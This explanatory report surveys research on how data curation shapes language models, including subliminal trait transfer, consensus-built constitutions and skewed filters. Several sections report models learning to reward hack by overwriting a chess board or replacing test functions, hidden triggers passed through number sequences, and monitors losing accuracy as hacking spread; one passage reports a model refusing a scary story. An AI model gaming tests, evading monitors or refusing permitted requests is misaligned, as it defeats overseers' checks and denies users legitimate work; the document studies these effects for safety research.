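The habit may have passed through subliminal learning, the transfer of traits through unrelated data, as well as through the written reasoning. Cloud and colleagues described this effect in 2025. In their main experiment, they told a teacher model in its system prompt that it loved owls, then had it continue lists of random numbers. They filtered out anything in the wrong format and trained a student, which started from the same model, on the remaining numbers. When asked for its favorite animal, the student was more likely to name the owl. The effect also appeared with code and reasoning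 traces.

According to *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), the format filter in the original number experiments removed 23–38% of the data, and each student trained on 10,000 of the remaining examples. The trait passed from teacher to student only if the two shared a starting model or behaved very similarly.

If GPT-4o-mini's responses had carried only a subliminal signal, they should not have affected other models, yet training on them led to more hacking than standard training in every model. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o-mini itself, so ariana_azarbal and colleagues think subliminal learning may have added to it there.

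#### How numbers can carry a preference

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer an explanation based on steering vectors. A steering vector is a fixed direction that researchers add to a model's internal activations to change its behavior. Let h(s, x) be the original model's activations for system prompt s and user prompt x. The teacher's vector is

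v_teacher = average of h(trait prompt, x) − h(neutral prompt, x),

and the student's vector is the average change in its activations after training, with the neutral prompt in both cases. As the student trained, its vector increasingly pointed in the same direction as the teacher's.

The vector makes the model talk about owls and also shifts the numbers the model writes, in ways that depend on that model's weights. A student with the same weights can predict those numbers better by learning the vector, and the preference for owls comes with it. In a different model, the vector would not have the same effect on numbers, so learning it would not help that student predict them.

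Blank and colleagues tested this by intervening on both the teacher and the student. When they cancelled the vector in the teacher while it wrote the numbers, nearly all of the effect on the student disappeared. When they reset the student's activations along its own vector, more than half of the trait disappeared. Some traits, such as a preference for raccoons or frogs, never transferred, and steering the original model toward those animals did not work either.

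#### How fragile the effect is

Most of these experiments used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a model's weights and trains a small add-on whose size is set by the rank. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), Nief, Fu and colleagues found that the effect depends heavily on the system prompt, is strongest at intermediate ranks, and disappears when training updates all the weights. The table shows how often a Qwen model mentioned wolves after training on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher model. Before training, it mentioned them 8.9% of the time.

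| System prompt in training | System prompt in testing | Rank 8 | Rank 32 | Rank 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen's default | Qwen's default | 20.8% | 50.4% | 22.0% |
| Qwen's default | None | 12.9% | 12.9% | 10.7% |
| "You are ChatGPT" | "You are ChatGPT" | 97.9% | 95.7% | 17.9% |

Blank and colleagues also found subliminal learning only with low-rank training, although they consider this part of how it works, not an artifact. Either way, the results provide little evidence about training that updates all of a model's weights.

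A model can keep traces of a trait even when a test of its responses finds none. Vo and colleagues gave three copies of a Qwen model a preference for owls and used each to start a chain of ten generations. Each generation was a fresh copy of the original model, trained on numbers its predecessor generated. The share of responses that mentioned owls fell from 100% in the teachers to 55.6% after one generation and 21.1% after ten. No step selected for owls, so the preference faded instead of growing as it does under repeated curation. Without the default system prompt, the tenth generation never mentioned owls, but its activations were still shifted in the teachers' direction. The team chose two of the three teachers because most of their output passed the filter, so other teachers might give different rates.

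#### Hacking, hidden triggers and skills

Later work extends the effect beyond favorite animals. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) finds it in eight new training tasks, and *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) finds that a student sometimes picks up a trait similar to the teacher's more strongly than the teacher's actual trait.

*Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports the result closest to reward hacking. The researchers steered a Qwen model to cheat in a chess environment where it could win only by hacking the game, for example by overwriting the board. This teacher wrote 100,000 number sequences, and a filter kept only digits and separators. Students trained on these numbers tried to hack in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. Students trained on numbers from an unsteered model, or from models steered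 in random directions, did so in at most 7.3% of games, so training on numbers alone doesn't explain the increase.

Dubiński and colleagues trained the students on the teacher's numbers by having them match its probabilities for the 32 most likely next tokens. These probabilities carry much more information than the one token the teacher wrote. Companies sometimes train students this way, but a pipeline that passes on only text doesn't include the probabilities.

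A second experiment compared the two kinds of training data, using a teacher that answered in French whenever a prompt mentioned a female name. Students trained on its probabilities for about 90,000 number sequences did the same for 23.5% of such prompts and for none with male names. A student trained on the numbers alone reached at most 17.0%, and that took 4.5 million sequences. Ordinary text transferred one skill with far less data. A student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to 44.1% after it was trained on 11,000 answers that a teacher good at counting letters gave to everyday instructions. There was no such gain when the original model answered the same prompts, or when the student came from a different model family than the skilled teacher.

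Dubiński and colleagues describe their results as proof that such transfer can happen, and do not claim that it matters in commercial training. Individual examples may contain nothing for a curator to object to. It is more practical to choose a teacher without the unwanted trait, or one built on a different base model from the student's, though some studies have found that traits can pass between model families through ordinary text.

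#### Selection without a teacher

In most of these experiments, the trait starts in the teacher. Long and Paulo (2026) used no teacher in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*. They trained models on about 20,000 lists of uniformly random numbers and estimated how much each number pushed a model toward naming a particular animal, such as the elephant, as its favorite. They then trained a new copy on the same lists but masked the numbers that pushed away from that animal, so the model still saw them but did not learn to predict them. This changed which animal the model named.

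Since the numbers were random, the preference can only have come from the selection. But producing it took a search aimed at one animal in one model. The most effective numbers differed between models and even between training runs of the same model, so an ordinary quality filter is unlikely to select them by chance. The note is preliminary, and Long and Paulo do not know why the method works.

### Dropping or penalizing hacks during reinforcement learning

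In SFT, a filter can only leave bad responses out. Reinforcement learning also lets the developer keep a bad response and lower its reward. *Steering RL Training* compared the two approaches on LeetCode programming problems. The model, Qwen3-4B, could pass by solving the problem or by writing its own version of the function that ran the tests. The prompt mentioned the function's name but did not point out the loophole.

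Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack 0.09% of the time. It found the loophole within about 80 to 100 training steps, and by the end it hacked in 79% of test responses. In another 14%, it solved the problem but still replaced the test function.

The training method generates 16 responses to each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Suppose two responses are correct, four are hacks and ten are wrong. A correct answer or a successful hack earns 1 point. The table shows how far each kind of response scores above or below the average. It leaves out the method's rescaling and a small reward for correct formatting.

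| Treatment of hacks | Correct | Hack | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +0.63 | +0.63 | −0.38 |
| Dropped | +0.83 | No effect | −0.17 |
| Penalized by 1 point | +0.88 | −0.13 | −0.13 |

Penalizing hacks makes them less likely, while dropping them only stops training from reinforcing them. With a monitor that identified every hack, the penalty kept hacking at about 0%, while dropping flagged responses let it rise to 0.9%. Both models also solved more problems than one trained without the loophole, for reasons that are unclear.

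Hacking rose slightly even though no hack contributed to training. The monitor did not flag correct solutions that also replaced the test function, and this habit kept growing when the team only dropped hacks. As in the experiment with GPT-4o-mini, the examples that passed the filter had honest outcomes, but the model still learned part of the unwanted behavior from them.

Real monitors make mistakes, so the team also tried less accurate ones, training three models in each condition. Across all monitors, hacking rose above 20% in four runs that dropped flagged responses and in one that penalized them. The difference was clearest with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge. During training, it caught roughly 85–95% of hacks but flagged so many legitimate responses that its overall accuracy was only about 50%. Penalizing flagged responses still protected against hacking, but when they were dropped instead,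 two of the three models learned to hack.

Dropping too many innocent responses can make hacking more likely. Each update then relies on fewer examples, so a hack that the monitor misses has more influence, especially since correct solutions are rare. Penalizing an innocent response instead discourages whatever good code it contains, and at the same monitor accuracy, penalties reduced coding performance slightly more than dropping did. A penalty can also be too small. If enough hacks go unpenalized, hacking may still earn more reward than average and continue to spread.

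A less accurate monitor prevented more hacking than a more accurate one. A probe that read the model's activations was right only 80% of the time during training, but penalties based on it eliminated hacking. Penalties based on a simulated monitor with 90% accuracy left an average hacking rate of 15%, because the model learned to hack in one of the three runs. The simulated monitor made its mistakes at random, while the probe may have detected early signs of hacking that the official definition did not cover.

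The team also tried inoculation prompting, which adds a system prompt during training that encourages hacking, then removes it for testing. This reverses the procedure used on GPT-4o-mini, where the model wrote responses with the prompt and trained on them without it. Inoculation was meant to work because a model that hacks when told to has less reason to hack when nobody asks. The method gave modest protection on average, but some models still learned to hack almost every time.

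When a filter runs during training, the model also changes in response to it. In runs where hacking took hold, the monitor's accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points from start to end. In one of them, responses grew unusually long, and the judge was worse at spotting hacks in long responses. These runs were too few to establish that the models had learned to evade the monitor, and all of them used one small model with its reasoning mode turned off.

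## Keeping or dropping the cases people disagree about

In the reward hacking experiments, a program either solved the task or did not, so a judge's verdict could be right or wrong. Many questions about values have no right answer, so raters can disagree about a response without anyone making a mistake. Curators often drop the items raters disagree on anyway. How much that matters depends on why the raters disagreed.

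### Noise and real disagreement

Developers usually drop contested items because they consider the labels noisy. Raters get tired, misread a response or interpret vague instructions differently, and a comparison with conflicting labels may teach a model little. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that the public release of Nvidia's HelpSteer2 preference data set left out pairs with high disagreement, which reduced it from 12,000 pairs to about 10,000.

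Suppose three people compare each pair of responses. The table shows the results of two rules in two cases. In the first case, one response really is better and each rater spots it 80% of the time. In the second, the population splits 60 to 40 between the responses.

| Rule | One response is better | People split 60 to 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every pair, use the majority vote | 90% of labels correct | 65% of labels match the larger group |
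| Keep only unanimous pairs | 52% of pairs kept, 98% of labels correct | 28% of pairs kept, 77% of labels match the larger group |

If disagreement is noise, the unanimity rule removes most of the errors but discards half the data. If disagreement reflects values, the rule discards most of the contested scenarios and makes the larger group look more dominant in what remains. Questions on which 95% of people agree would pass 86% of the time. If 30% of the candidates were contested and the rest were these easier questions, the rule would reduce the contested share to about 12%.

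### What annotators disagree about

Zhang and colleagues obtained the individual ratings behind HelpSteer2 and a second data set, MultiPref, which has 10,000 pairs of responses with four raters each. They counted a pair as diverging if raters preferred different responses and at least one of them felt strongly. In MultiPref, 39% of pairs diverged, compared with 24% in HelpSteer2. They then examined samples of these pairs by hand to find out why raters disagreed, and often found more than one cause.

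| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, for example in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Factual or other errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Two different styles of refusal | 20% | 0% |
| Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
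| What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |

Most of these disagreements are about style, so dropping them would probably change a model's expressed values little. But the mix depends on the scenarios. MultiPref includes prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data, which is probably why its disagreements involve safety and refusals much more often. The same filter would therefore remove a good number of safety questions from MultiPref, but mostly questions of style from the other data set.

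### How preference models treat contested pairs

A majority vote records a three-to-one split the same way as a unanimous choice. Training on every individual label should preserve the difference. Under the standard formula, a 60–40 split corresponds to a gap of about 0.4 between the two responses' scores, and a 95–5 split to a gap of about 2.9.

Zhang and colleagues found that even preference models trained on every label gave contested pairs score gaps similar to those for agreed pairs. They tested whether a small gap could identify the pairs on which raters strongly disagreed, using AUROC, a measure on which guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. Standard preference models scored between 0.40 and 0.49.

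The team then trained models to predict a spread of scores for each response instead of a single number. A response that some people love and others hate should get a wide spread. These models scored between 0.58 and 0.65, which is better but still far from reliable. The best of them chose the preferred response about as often as the standard models did.

Language models acting as judges had the same problem. On MultiPref, a judge named a winner in 74% of the pairs people disagreed on and 73% of the pairs they agreed on. When people disagreed about whether to comply or refuse, the judge favored the complying response 68% of the time and the refusal 18% of the time. A developer who used this judge to curate scenarios would therefore tend to settle such cases in favor of compliance.

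### When dropping makes sense

These results give developers a good reason to drop some contested pairs. A standard preference model learns the majority's view roughly as firmly as if everyone shared it, and the language model trained on its scores may then express that view with the same confidence. Dropping contested pairs avoids this and also removes some pairs in which a rater missed an error.

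*Diverging Preferences* recommends removing contested items from benchmarks that measure general ability. The team used its new preference model to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark built from real user requests. In 21 of them, the disagreement was about whether to comply or refuse, and WildBench's judge favored compliance every time. A model that consistently refused such requests would lose points for a choice many people support.

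Training is different, because users will still ask the model contested questions after release. Google DeepMind's experiments with Gemini showed that a model can respond to questions missing from its training data with behavior it learned from other examples, so dropping a question does not make the model neutral on it. A developer could instead keep the scenario and train on a response that explains the main positions or asks what the user meant. *Diverging Preferences* does not compare language models trained with and without the contested pairs, so it cannot show which approach works better.

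### Choosing principles by consensus

Developers can also filter the principles in a constitution by how much people agree on them. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, tried this in 2023. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, describe how they asked 1,002 American adults to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot:

1. The team recruited a sample that was representative by age, gender, income and region, but screened out people who had not recently read about or discussed generative AI. In pilots without this screening, many statements were off topic.
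2. Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on each other's statements. The team supplied 21 statements to start with, and participants added 1,127.
3. Moderators removed duplicates and statements that were hateful, irrelevant or nonsensical, which left 275.
4. Polis grouped participants by their voting patterns and found two opinion groups.
5. The team kept the statements with the most agreement across both groups, merged similar ones and rewrote them as 75 principles.

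Moderators removed about three quarters of the statements. They rejected "The AI should report illegal activity", for example, because a chatbot could not do so. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI*, a separate account of the project, acknowledges that reasonable people could disagree with such choices.

The fifth step used a measure called group-aware consensus. For a statement s, it multiplies the probabilities that a random member of each group g agrees:

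GAC(s) = ∏ P(agree | g, s).

The cutoff was 0.723, which a statement reaches if about 85% of each group agrees. Suppose 95% of the larger group supports a statement but only 60% of the smaller group does. Its score is 0.57, so it fails, even though about 83% of all participants support it, based on the group sizes of 708 and 386 in the raw data.

This protects the smaller group from being outvoted. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a paper on legal theory, points out that the process still involves a kind of majority rule. A minority that is spread across both groups, or is too small to form its own group, can still be outvoted.

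Huang and colleagues counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's own constitution and set the cutoff so that the public constitution would have the same number. They did not base it on a judgment about how much agreement is enough. The median statement scored 0.70, so more than half of the moderated statements fell below the cutoff.

The dropped statements included two opposing ones, one that put the common good above individual rights and one that put individual liberty above collective welfare. Without them, the constitution has no guidance on how to weigh individual rights against the common good. Most statements were less divisive. The team measured polarization as 1 minus the difference between the shares who agreed and disagreed. The median was 0.25, which is a split of about 88 to 12 if everyone either agreed or disagreed.

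### How the public constitution changed the model

About half of the ideas in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public version put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. It described what the model should do more often than what it should avoid.

Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same, including the prompts. The comparison therefore isolates the effect of the principles but not of the consensus filter, because the two constitutions also had different authors. Testing the filter would require another model trained on the public statements without the cutoff.

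| Measure | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| Grade-school math (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness (Elo) | 6 ± 9.1 | 8 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness (Elo) | 0 ± 8.9 | 22 ± 8.9 |

Elo scores come from people's choices between two models. A gap of 22 points means people would choose the higher-scoring model about 53% of the time. Huang and colleagues call this difference barely statistically significant, while Anthropic's account reports no significant difference.

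The public model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, with an especially clear improvement on disability. On political survey questions, its answers were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of Americans across the political spectrum. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the model more often declining to give opinions, probably because of its principles about impartiality. If so, this constitution made the model less willing to take political sides but didn't move it left or right.

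The public model was more willing to answer contested questions of fact. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained why the landing was not faked, while the other model said it had no view. But the researchers wrote such prompts to bring out differences, so these examples don't show how often the models differed in ordinary use.

People who agree on a principle may still disagree about its results. The principle "Choose the response that is least scary" passed the cutoff, and the public model then refused a user's request for a scary story.

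The choice of scenarios also limited how much the principles could affect the models. Anthropic used its existing prompts for both models and now calls this "likely a mistake", because some public principles may not have been relevant to any of those prompts. For instance, a principle about disability can have little effect if no prompt raises the subject.

Early versions of both models replied to "hey" by apologizing for their previous responses, because harmlessness data had too much influence on the preference model. Anthropic fixed this by giving that data less weight.

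### Choosing principles by how they overlap

In *C3AI*, Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025) instead selected principles to get a shorter constitution that worked as well as a long one. They gave a small Llama model one principle at a time and had it choose between the two responses in each pair from existing preference data. If two principles nearly always led to the same choices, one of them was redundant.

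The team built a network in which principles that led to similar choices had stronger links. It then kept principles that were not redundant, fell consistently into the same cluster and had reasonably strong links to others. This cut Anthropic's 58 principles to 15 without human labels. A possible drawback is that the last requirement could remove a principle simply because it leads to unusual choices and so has weak links.

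Kyrychenko and colleagues tested the shorter list by training two models, one with each set of principles, on the same 11,230 conversations from Anthropic's harmlessness data.

| Test | No constitution | All 58 principles | Selected 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting jailbreaks (higher is better) | 0.447 | 0.580 | 0.679 |
| Resisting misuse (higher is better) | 0.493 | 0.700 | 0.688 |
| Excessive caution (lower is better) | 0.560 | 0.420 | 0.390 |
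| General knowledge (higher is better) | 0.658 | 0.660 | 0.663 |

The shorter constitution did about as well overall and better against jailbreaks. With the scenarios held constant, most of the principles were apparently unnecessary for performing well on these tests, although the tests did not cover everything the omitted principles address.

Neither model followed its constitution especially well. A separate copy of Llama compared their responses with the original model's on each of the 58 principles. The trained models won about 46% of these comparisons on average. They did well on principles such as avoiding aggression (about 63%) but poorly on putting humanity first (about 25%).

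Principles that describe good behavior had 27% higher odds of agreeing with human choices than principles that describe bad behavior. Yet the trained models did better on several principles about what to avoid. A curator who selects principles by how well they match human preferences may therefore choose some that are hard to teach. The training prompts may partly explain the models' results, since they came from data about harm and gave the models few chances to practice being friendly or benefiting humanity.

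### Keeping scenarios on which models disagree

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) deliberately looked for disagreement to find weaknesses in model specifications, the documents that describe how a developer wants its models to behave. Their scenarios forced a choice between two values, as in the study of Olmo's values.

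1. The team drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Claude had expressed in real conversations.
2. Three generators, two Claude models and OpenAI's o3, wrote a scenario for each pair. They also wrote two versions in which the user clearly favored one of the values. In one scenario, a user wants a paragraph promising that a move to the cloud will halve IT costs, with no caveats.
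3. The team removed refusals and incomplete attempts, which left over 410,000 scenarios.
4. Twelve models from four companies answered them. For each scenario, Claude 4 Opus described a range of possible answers from 0 (strongly against a value) to 6 (strongly for it), and a classifier matched each response to a score.
5. The team calculated the standard deviation of the twelve scores for each value, took the larger of the two and kept scenarios that reached 1.5. When scenarios were similar, it favored those with more disagreement.

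If six models score 1 and six score 5, the standard deviation is 2 and the filter keeps the scenario. If eleven models give the same score, it keeps the scenario only if the twelfth scores at the opposite end of the scale. The filter therefore favors scenarios that split the models broadly over those where only one model differs. It kept 43,960 scenarios on which the twelve models disagreed, and the team made a separate set of 26,295 that divided OpenAI's models.

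Three judge models then checked responses from five OpenAI models against OpenAI's published Model Spec. All five models broke the rules or were borderline in 1.1% of randomly sampled scenarios, compared with 5.1% of scenarios that divided OpenAI's models. Zhang and colleagues argue that if models respond in very different ways and every response breaks a rule, the rules may conflict. For instance, refusing a request might violate the rule to assume good intentions, while answering it might violate a safety rule.

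In another 18% of the scenarios that divided OpenAI's models, all five responses passed. The Spec allowed very different answers in these scenarios but didn't specify which was best. But the judges' verdicts are uncertain. In one comparison, Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48% of responses and o3 flagged 36%, and the rates differed partly because the two judges interpreted the same rules differently.

Disagreement between models is also an imperfect guide to disagreement between people. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although under the Spec they should present views from across the spectrum. A filter that kept only scenarios on which models diverge would have dropped this one. The data also has too few scenarios about serious biological and chemical risks, because the models generating the scenarios refused to write some of them. Zhang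 and colleagues used the scenarios only to test models, so the effect of training on such a set remains unknown.

### OpenAI's public survey

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, which OpenAI used to look for disagreement among people. OpenAI selected synthetic prompts for which the ideal response might be subjective. It doesn't explain the selection in more detail but acknowledges that the choice of prompts shaped the feedback.

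Each prompt came with four responses. OpenAI generated three to represent different realistic opinions about the best answer, and the fourth came from GPT-4o. Each participant ranked the responses to 5 to 20 prompts and explained their choices. A reasoning model then ranked the same responses according to the Model Spec, and its rankings matched the participants' about 80% of the time. Most of the disagreements involved political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories.

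OpenAI turned these gaps into proposed changes in two ways. A researcher read the responses and drafted changes. Separately, a model proposed changes and kept those that brought its rankings closer to the participants'. The researcher noticed subtler points, such as indirect signs of suicidal intent, but the automated method could handle more data.

OpenAI adopted some proposals, deferred others and rejected some on principle or because they were impractical. LLMBase's news report *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) says the update covered guidelines for generating political content. OpenAI's reviewers also considered risks that participants had not been asked about, such as looser rules enabling mass manipulation.

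OpenAI selected prompts that people disagreed about, but when it selected changes, it focused on preferences that participants shared and left their disagreements for future research. This is a reasonable way to set a single default, but it means that the questions that divided participants most had the least influence on the result.

### When the responses are too alike

Even a curator who keeps every contested scenario can miss disagreement if the responses are too similar. Suppose a user mentions a bereavement, and some people would prefer a religious reply and others a secular one. If all the responses are secular, raters can't express that preference, and their choices will reflect something else, such as length.

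In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, using everyday prompts and responses chosen to reflect different values. They compared values on two scales, one from traditional to secular and the other from survival (an emphasis on economic and physical security) to self-expression. People in every country varied widely on both. When 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, nearly all their responses leaned toward secular values and self-expression, and the responses matched only 41% of people's preferences.

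Preference data usually contains responses that a model generates independently. Only 15% of sets of four such responses included one that expressed traditional values, and 30% included one that expressed survival values. Making the sampling more random did not reliably help, because it varied the wording more than the values.

The remedy was to have one model write all four responses together and instruct it to "represent diverse values". Coverage rose to 60% for traditional values and 53% for survival values. If 15% of sets of four independently generated responses include a traditional one, each response has about a 4% chance of being traditional, so reaching 60% that way would take around 23 responses instead of four.

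Zhang and colleagues then tested whether models could learn from these responses. They used the same PRISM prompts throughout and had GPT-4o choose whichever response better matched a given value. Models fine-tuned on independent responses expressed that value better than the original model only about half the time, no better than chance, even when the responses came from 21 different models. Models fine-tuned on the more varied responses from a single model did so 70% to 90% of the time.

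This result fits Bhatia and colleagues' finding that preference training changes a model's stances only when the paired responses differ in stance. It also isolates the effect of the responses, because the scenarios and the judge stayed the same. But the judge applied one value consistently. Real raters are less consistent and differ from one another, so training on their choices might have a smaller effect.

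The team used the method to build Community Alignment, a public data set of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. Two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. In the first exchange of each conversation, raters saw three deliberately varied responses and one ordinary one. At least ten people rated the responses to each of 2,582 prompts, and the data set keeps their individual choices, so later users can decide how to treat the disagreements.

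## How to detect and correct a skewed selection

A developer can find out whether a filter changed the mix of a data set by comparing the data before and after filtering. This takes little work if someone saved the rejected items and is often impossible otherwise. Two well-known comparisons, one of images and one of web text, each found that a filter with a narrow purpose had changed the data in ways nobody intended, though neither involved training scenarios or measured expressed values.

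### Images of women in OpenAI's filtered data

Before training DALL·E 2, its 2022 image generator, OpenAI removed violent and sexual images from hundreds of millions of captioned pictures. *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* explains that the company set its classifiers to catch nearly all such images, even if they also caught harmless ones. OpenAI reasoned that teaching a model more later is much easier than making it forget something. The filters removed about 5% of the data, and most of the removed images did not break OpenAI's rules.

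To check the filters, OpenAI trained two copies of an earlier model, GLIDE, with the same settings, one on the unfiltered data and one on the filtered data. The copy trained on filtered data produced less explicit content, as intended. But it also drew almost only men for the prompt "a ceo", while the other copy drew more men than women.

OpenAI then counted words in the captions. Filtering had lowered the frequency of "woman" by 14% and of "man" by 6%, so the ratio of "woman" to "man" had fallen by about 9%, which seems small compared with the change in the pictures of CEOs. Perhaps the filters removed women more often in some contexts than in others, or the model amplified a modest shift. Either way, the average over the whole data set understated the effect on that prompt.

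OpenAI suggested two causes. The original data may have shown women in sexual contexts more often than men, and the classifiers may have been biased. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card*, which covers the next version of the generator, repeats both.

OpenAI corrected the skew by giving some of the remaining images more weight in training. With these weights, one of the two words appeared 1% less often than in the unfiltered data and the other 1% more often. After further training with the weights, the filtered copy of GLIDE produced pictures for the problem prompts that were much closer to those of the unfiltered copy, although OpenAI gives no figure for this.

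### Web text about minorities in C4

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge et al., 2021) examined C4, a large collection of English web pages used for pretraining. One filtering step deleted every page that contained any word on a blocklist, which was originally used to keep offensive words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions.

The team compared C4 with a version that skipped this step. They matched each page to a variety of English using a statistical model built from 60 million tweets and census data for the places where the tweets were sent.

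| Variety of English | Pages the blocklist removed |
|---|---|
| African American | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned | 32% |
| White-aligned | 6.2% |
| Other | 7.2% |

The team also sorted a random sample of 100,000 pages removed by the blocklist into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Other clusters dealt with medicine, science, law or politics.

The blocklist was more likely to remove pages that mentioned a sexual orientation than pages that mentioned a race or ethnicity. The researchers read 50 of the removed pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay" and found that 22% and 36% of these, respectively, were neither offensive nor sexual, and several discussed subjects such as same-sex marriage. The blocklist was therefore imprecise, though most of the pages they read were the kind it was meant to remove.

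Dodge and colleagues recommend against blocklists and expect models trained on C4 to do worse on text by and about these groups. They did not test this by training a model on the version of C4 without the blocklist. Their method of labeling dialect was developed on tweets and may be less reliable for web pages.

### Checking a filter on training scenarios

The same comparison works for model-written scenarios. A developer first labels every candidate by features such as topic, how much is at stake, and whether the user's wishes conflict with a rule. A model can do the labeling, but preferably not the one that acts as curator, and it shouldn't know which candidates passed.

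Labeling errors can hide part of a skew. In the earlier example of 10,000 scenarios, a judge kept 20% of the 3,000 scenarios with a conflict and 60% of the other 7,000. If a random tenth of each group is mislabeled, the measured keep rates will be about 28% and 58%, so the gap between them will shrink from 40 percentage points to about 30.

Each keep rate s is an estimate, with a standard error of √(s(1 − s)/n) for n candidates. In the example, the 95% intervals run from 18.6% to 21.4% for conflicts and from 58.9% to 61.1% for the rest, so chance can't explain the gap. Keep rates for rare kinds of scenario are less certain. If 10 of 50 candidates pass, the true rate could be from about 11% to 33%. If none of 30 pass, the true rate could still be nearly 10%.

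A developer who compares 100 kinds of scenario should also expect about five to look skewed by chance. To guard against this when they audited the Olmo preference data, Bhalla and colleagues split the data in half and kept only the differences that pointed the same way in both halves.

Keep rates can also show that a filter does not do what its users assume. According to *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025), a quality filter trained to recognize text like Wikipedia's kept 85% of all sentences but 93.5% of the harmful ones, which slightly raised the harmful share of the data.

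#### Differences nobody thought to label

Labels reveal only the differences someone decided to look for. A developer can find others by training a classifier to tell kept scenarios from rejected ones, then testing it on scenarios left out of its training. An AUROC of 0.5 means the classifier found no systematic difference. In the example, a classifier given only whether each scenario contained a conflict would score 0.67.

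A filter that removes nonsense should leave a detectable difference, so a high score is not a fault in itself. Whether it indicates a problem depends on which features the classifier relies on, and the developer can look for these by reading the scenarios it most confidently marks as rejected.

#### Reading the rejected scenarios

The judge may have been right to reject more conflicts, because the generator may have written more contrived ones. To find out, someone has to read a random sample of the rejected scenarios, preferably mixed with kept ones so that the reader doesn't know which the judge rejected.

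Suppose the reader samples 200 of the 5,200 rejects, of which about 92 will contain conflicts. The reader finds half of these realistic, but only a tenth of the other rejects. If the sample is typical, the judge wrongly rejected about 1,200 conflicts and 280 other scenarios. If it had kept them, conflicts would have made up 29% of the training set, close to their original 30%, so nearly all of the drop to 12.5% came from the judge's mistakes. If the reader had instead found all the rejected conflicts contrived, the lower keep rate for conflicts would have been justified, and the generator would need fixing.

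#### Trying a second curator

Running a second curator on the same candidates helps show how much of a gap depends on the choice of curator. If the second keeps 55% of conflicts and 60% of the rest, the large gap is specific to the first. If both keep a much smaller share of conflicts than of the rest, the scenarios may be the cause, or the curators may share a bias. Christian and colleagues' results suggest that two preference models built on the same language model often share biases, so the second curator should come from a different model family or be a person.

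*AboutMe* (2024) used this approach on web pages, running several filters on the same pages and grouping them by what their creators wrote about themselves. Because developers choose very different cutoffs, the study compared each filter's top-scoring and bottom-scoring tenths, where its scores allowed this, to show whose pages a strict cutoff would keep and whose a lenient one would remove. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024), a review of such studies, reports that text filters removed pages at different rates depending on their topic and region. It also cites evidence that common cleaning steps for tabular data removed more records from historically disadvantaged groups and made the resulting models less fair.

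### Reweighting the remaining data

The simplest way to restore the original mix is to weight each remaining scenario by the share its kind had before filtering, divided by the share that kind has afterward. Conflicts get a weight of 30% / 12.5% = 2.4, and the other scenarios get 70% / 87.5% = 0.8. Multiplying each example's training loss by its weight makes the 600 conflicts count as 1,440 and the 4,200 others as 3,360, which restores the shares of 30% and 70%.

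Unequal weights make the data less informative, because the average now depends more heavily on a few examples. The effective sample size measures this loss:

(Σw)² / Σw² = 4,800² / (600 × 2.4² + 4,200 × 0.8²) = 3,750.

The weighted set of 4,800 scenarios therefore estimates an average about as precisely as 3,750 equally weighted ones. The developer could also restore the mix by keeping all 600 conflicts and 1,400 of the others, but that would leave only 2,000 scenarios.

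OpenAI had too many kinds of image to label by hand, so it let a classifier set the weights. The company drew equal samples from the filtered and unfiltered data and trained the classifier to predict which one an image came from. The weight is

w = P(unfiltered | image) / P(filtered | image).

If the classifier gives an image an 80% chance of coming from the unfiltered data, the image gets a weight of 4. A conflict scenario in the running example would get a 71% chance, and so the same weight of 2.4 as before.

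OpenAI deliberately used a simple classifier to correct the skew. A very powerful one might learn the filter's exact rule. It would then give every remaining image the same weight, because each is over-represented in the filtered data by the same factor, and the skew would stay. A simple classifier picks up broad categories instead, such as pictures of women. For detecting a skew, however, a stronger classifier is better.

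### What reweighting cannot restore

No weight can bring back a kind of scenario that the filter removed entirely, because there is no example left to multiply.

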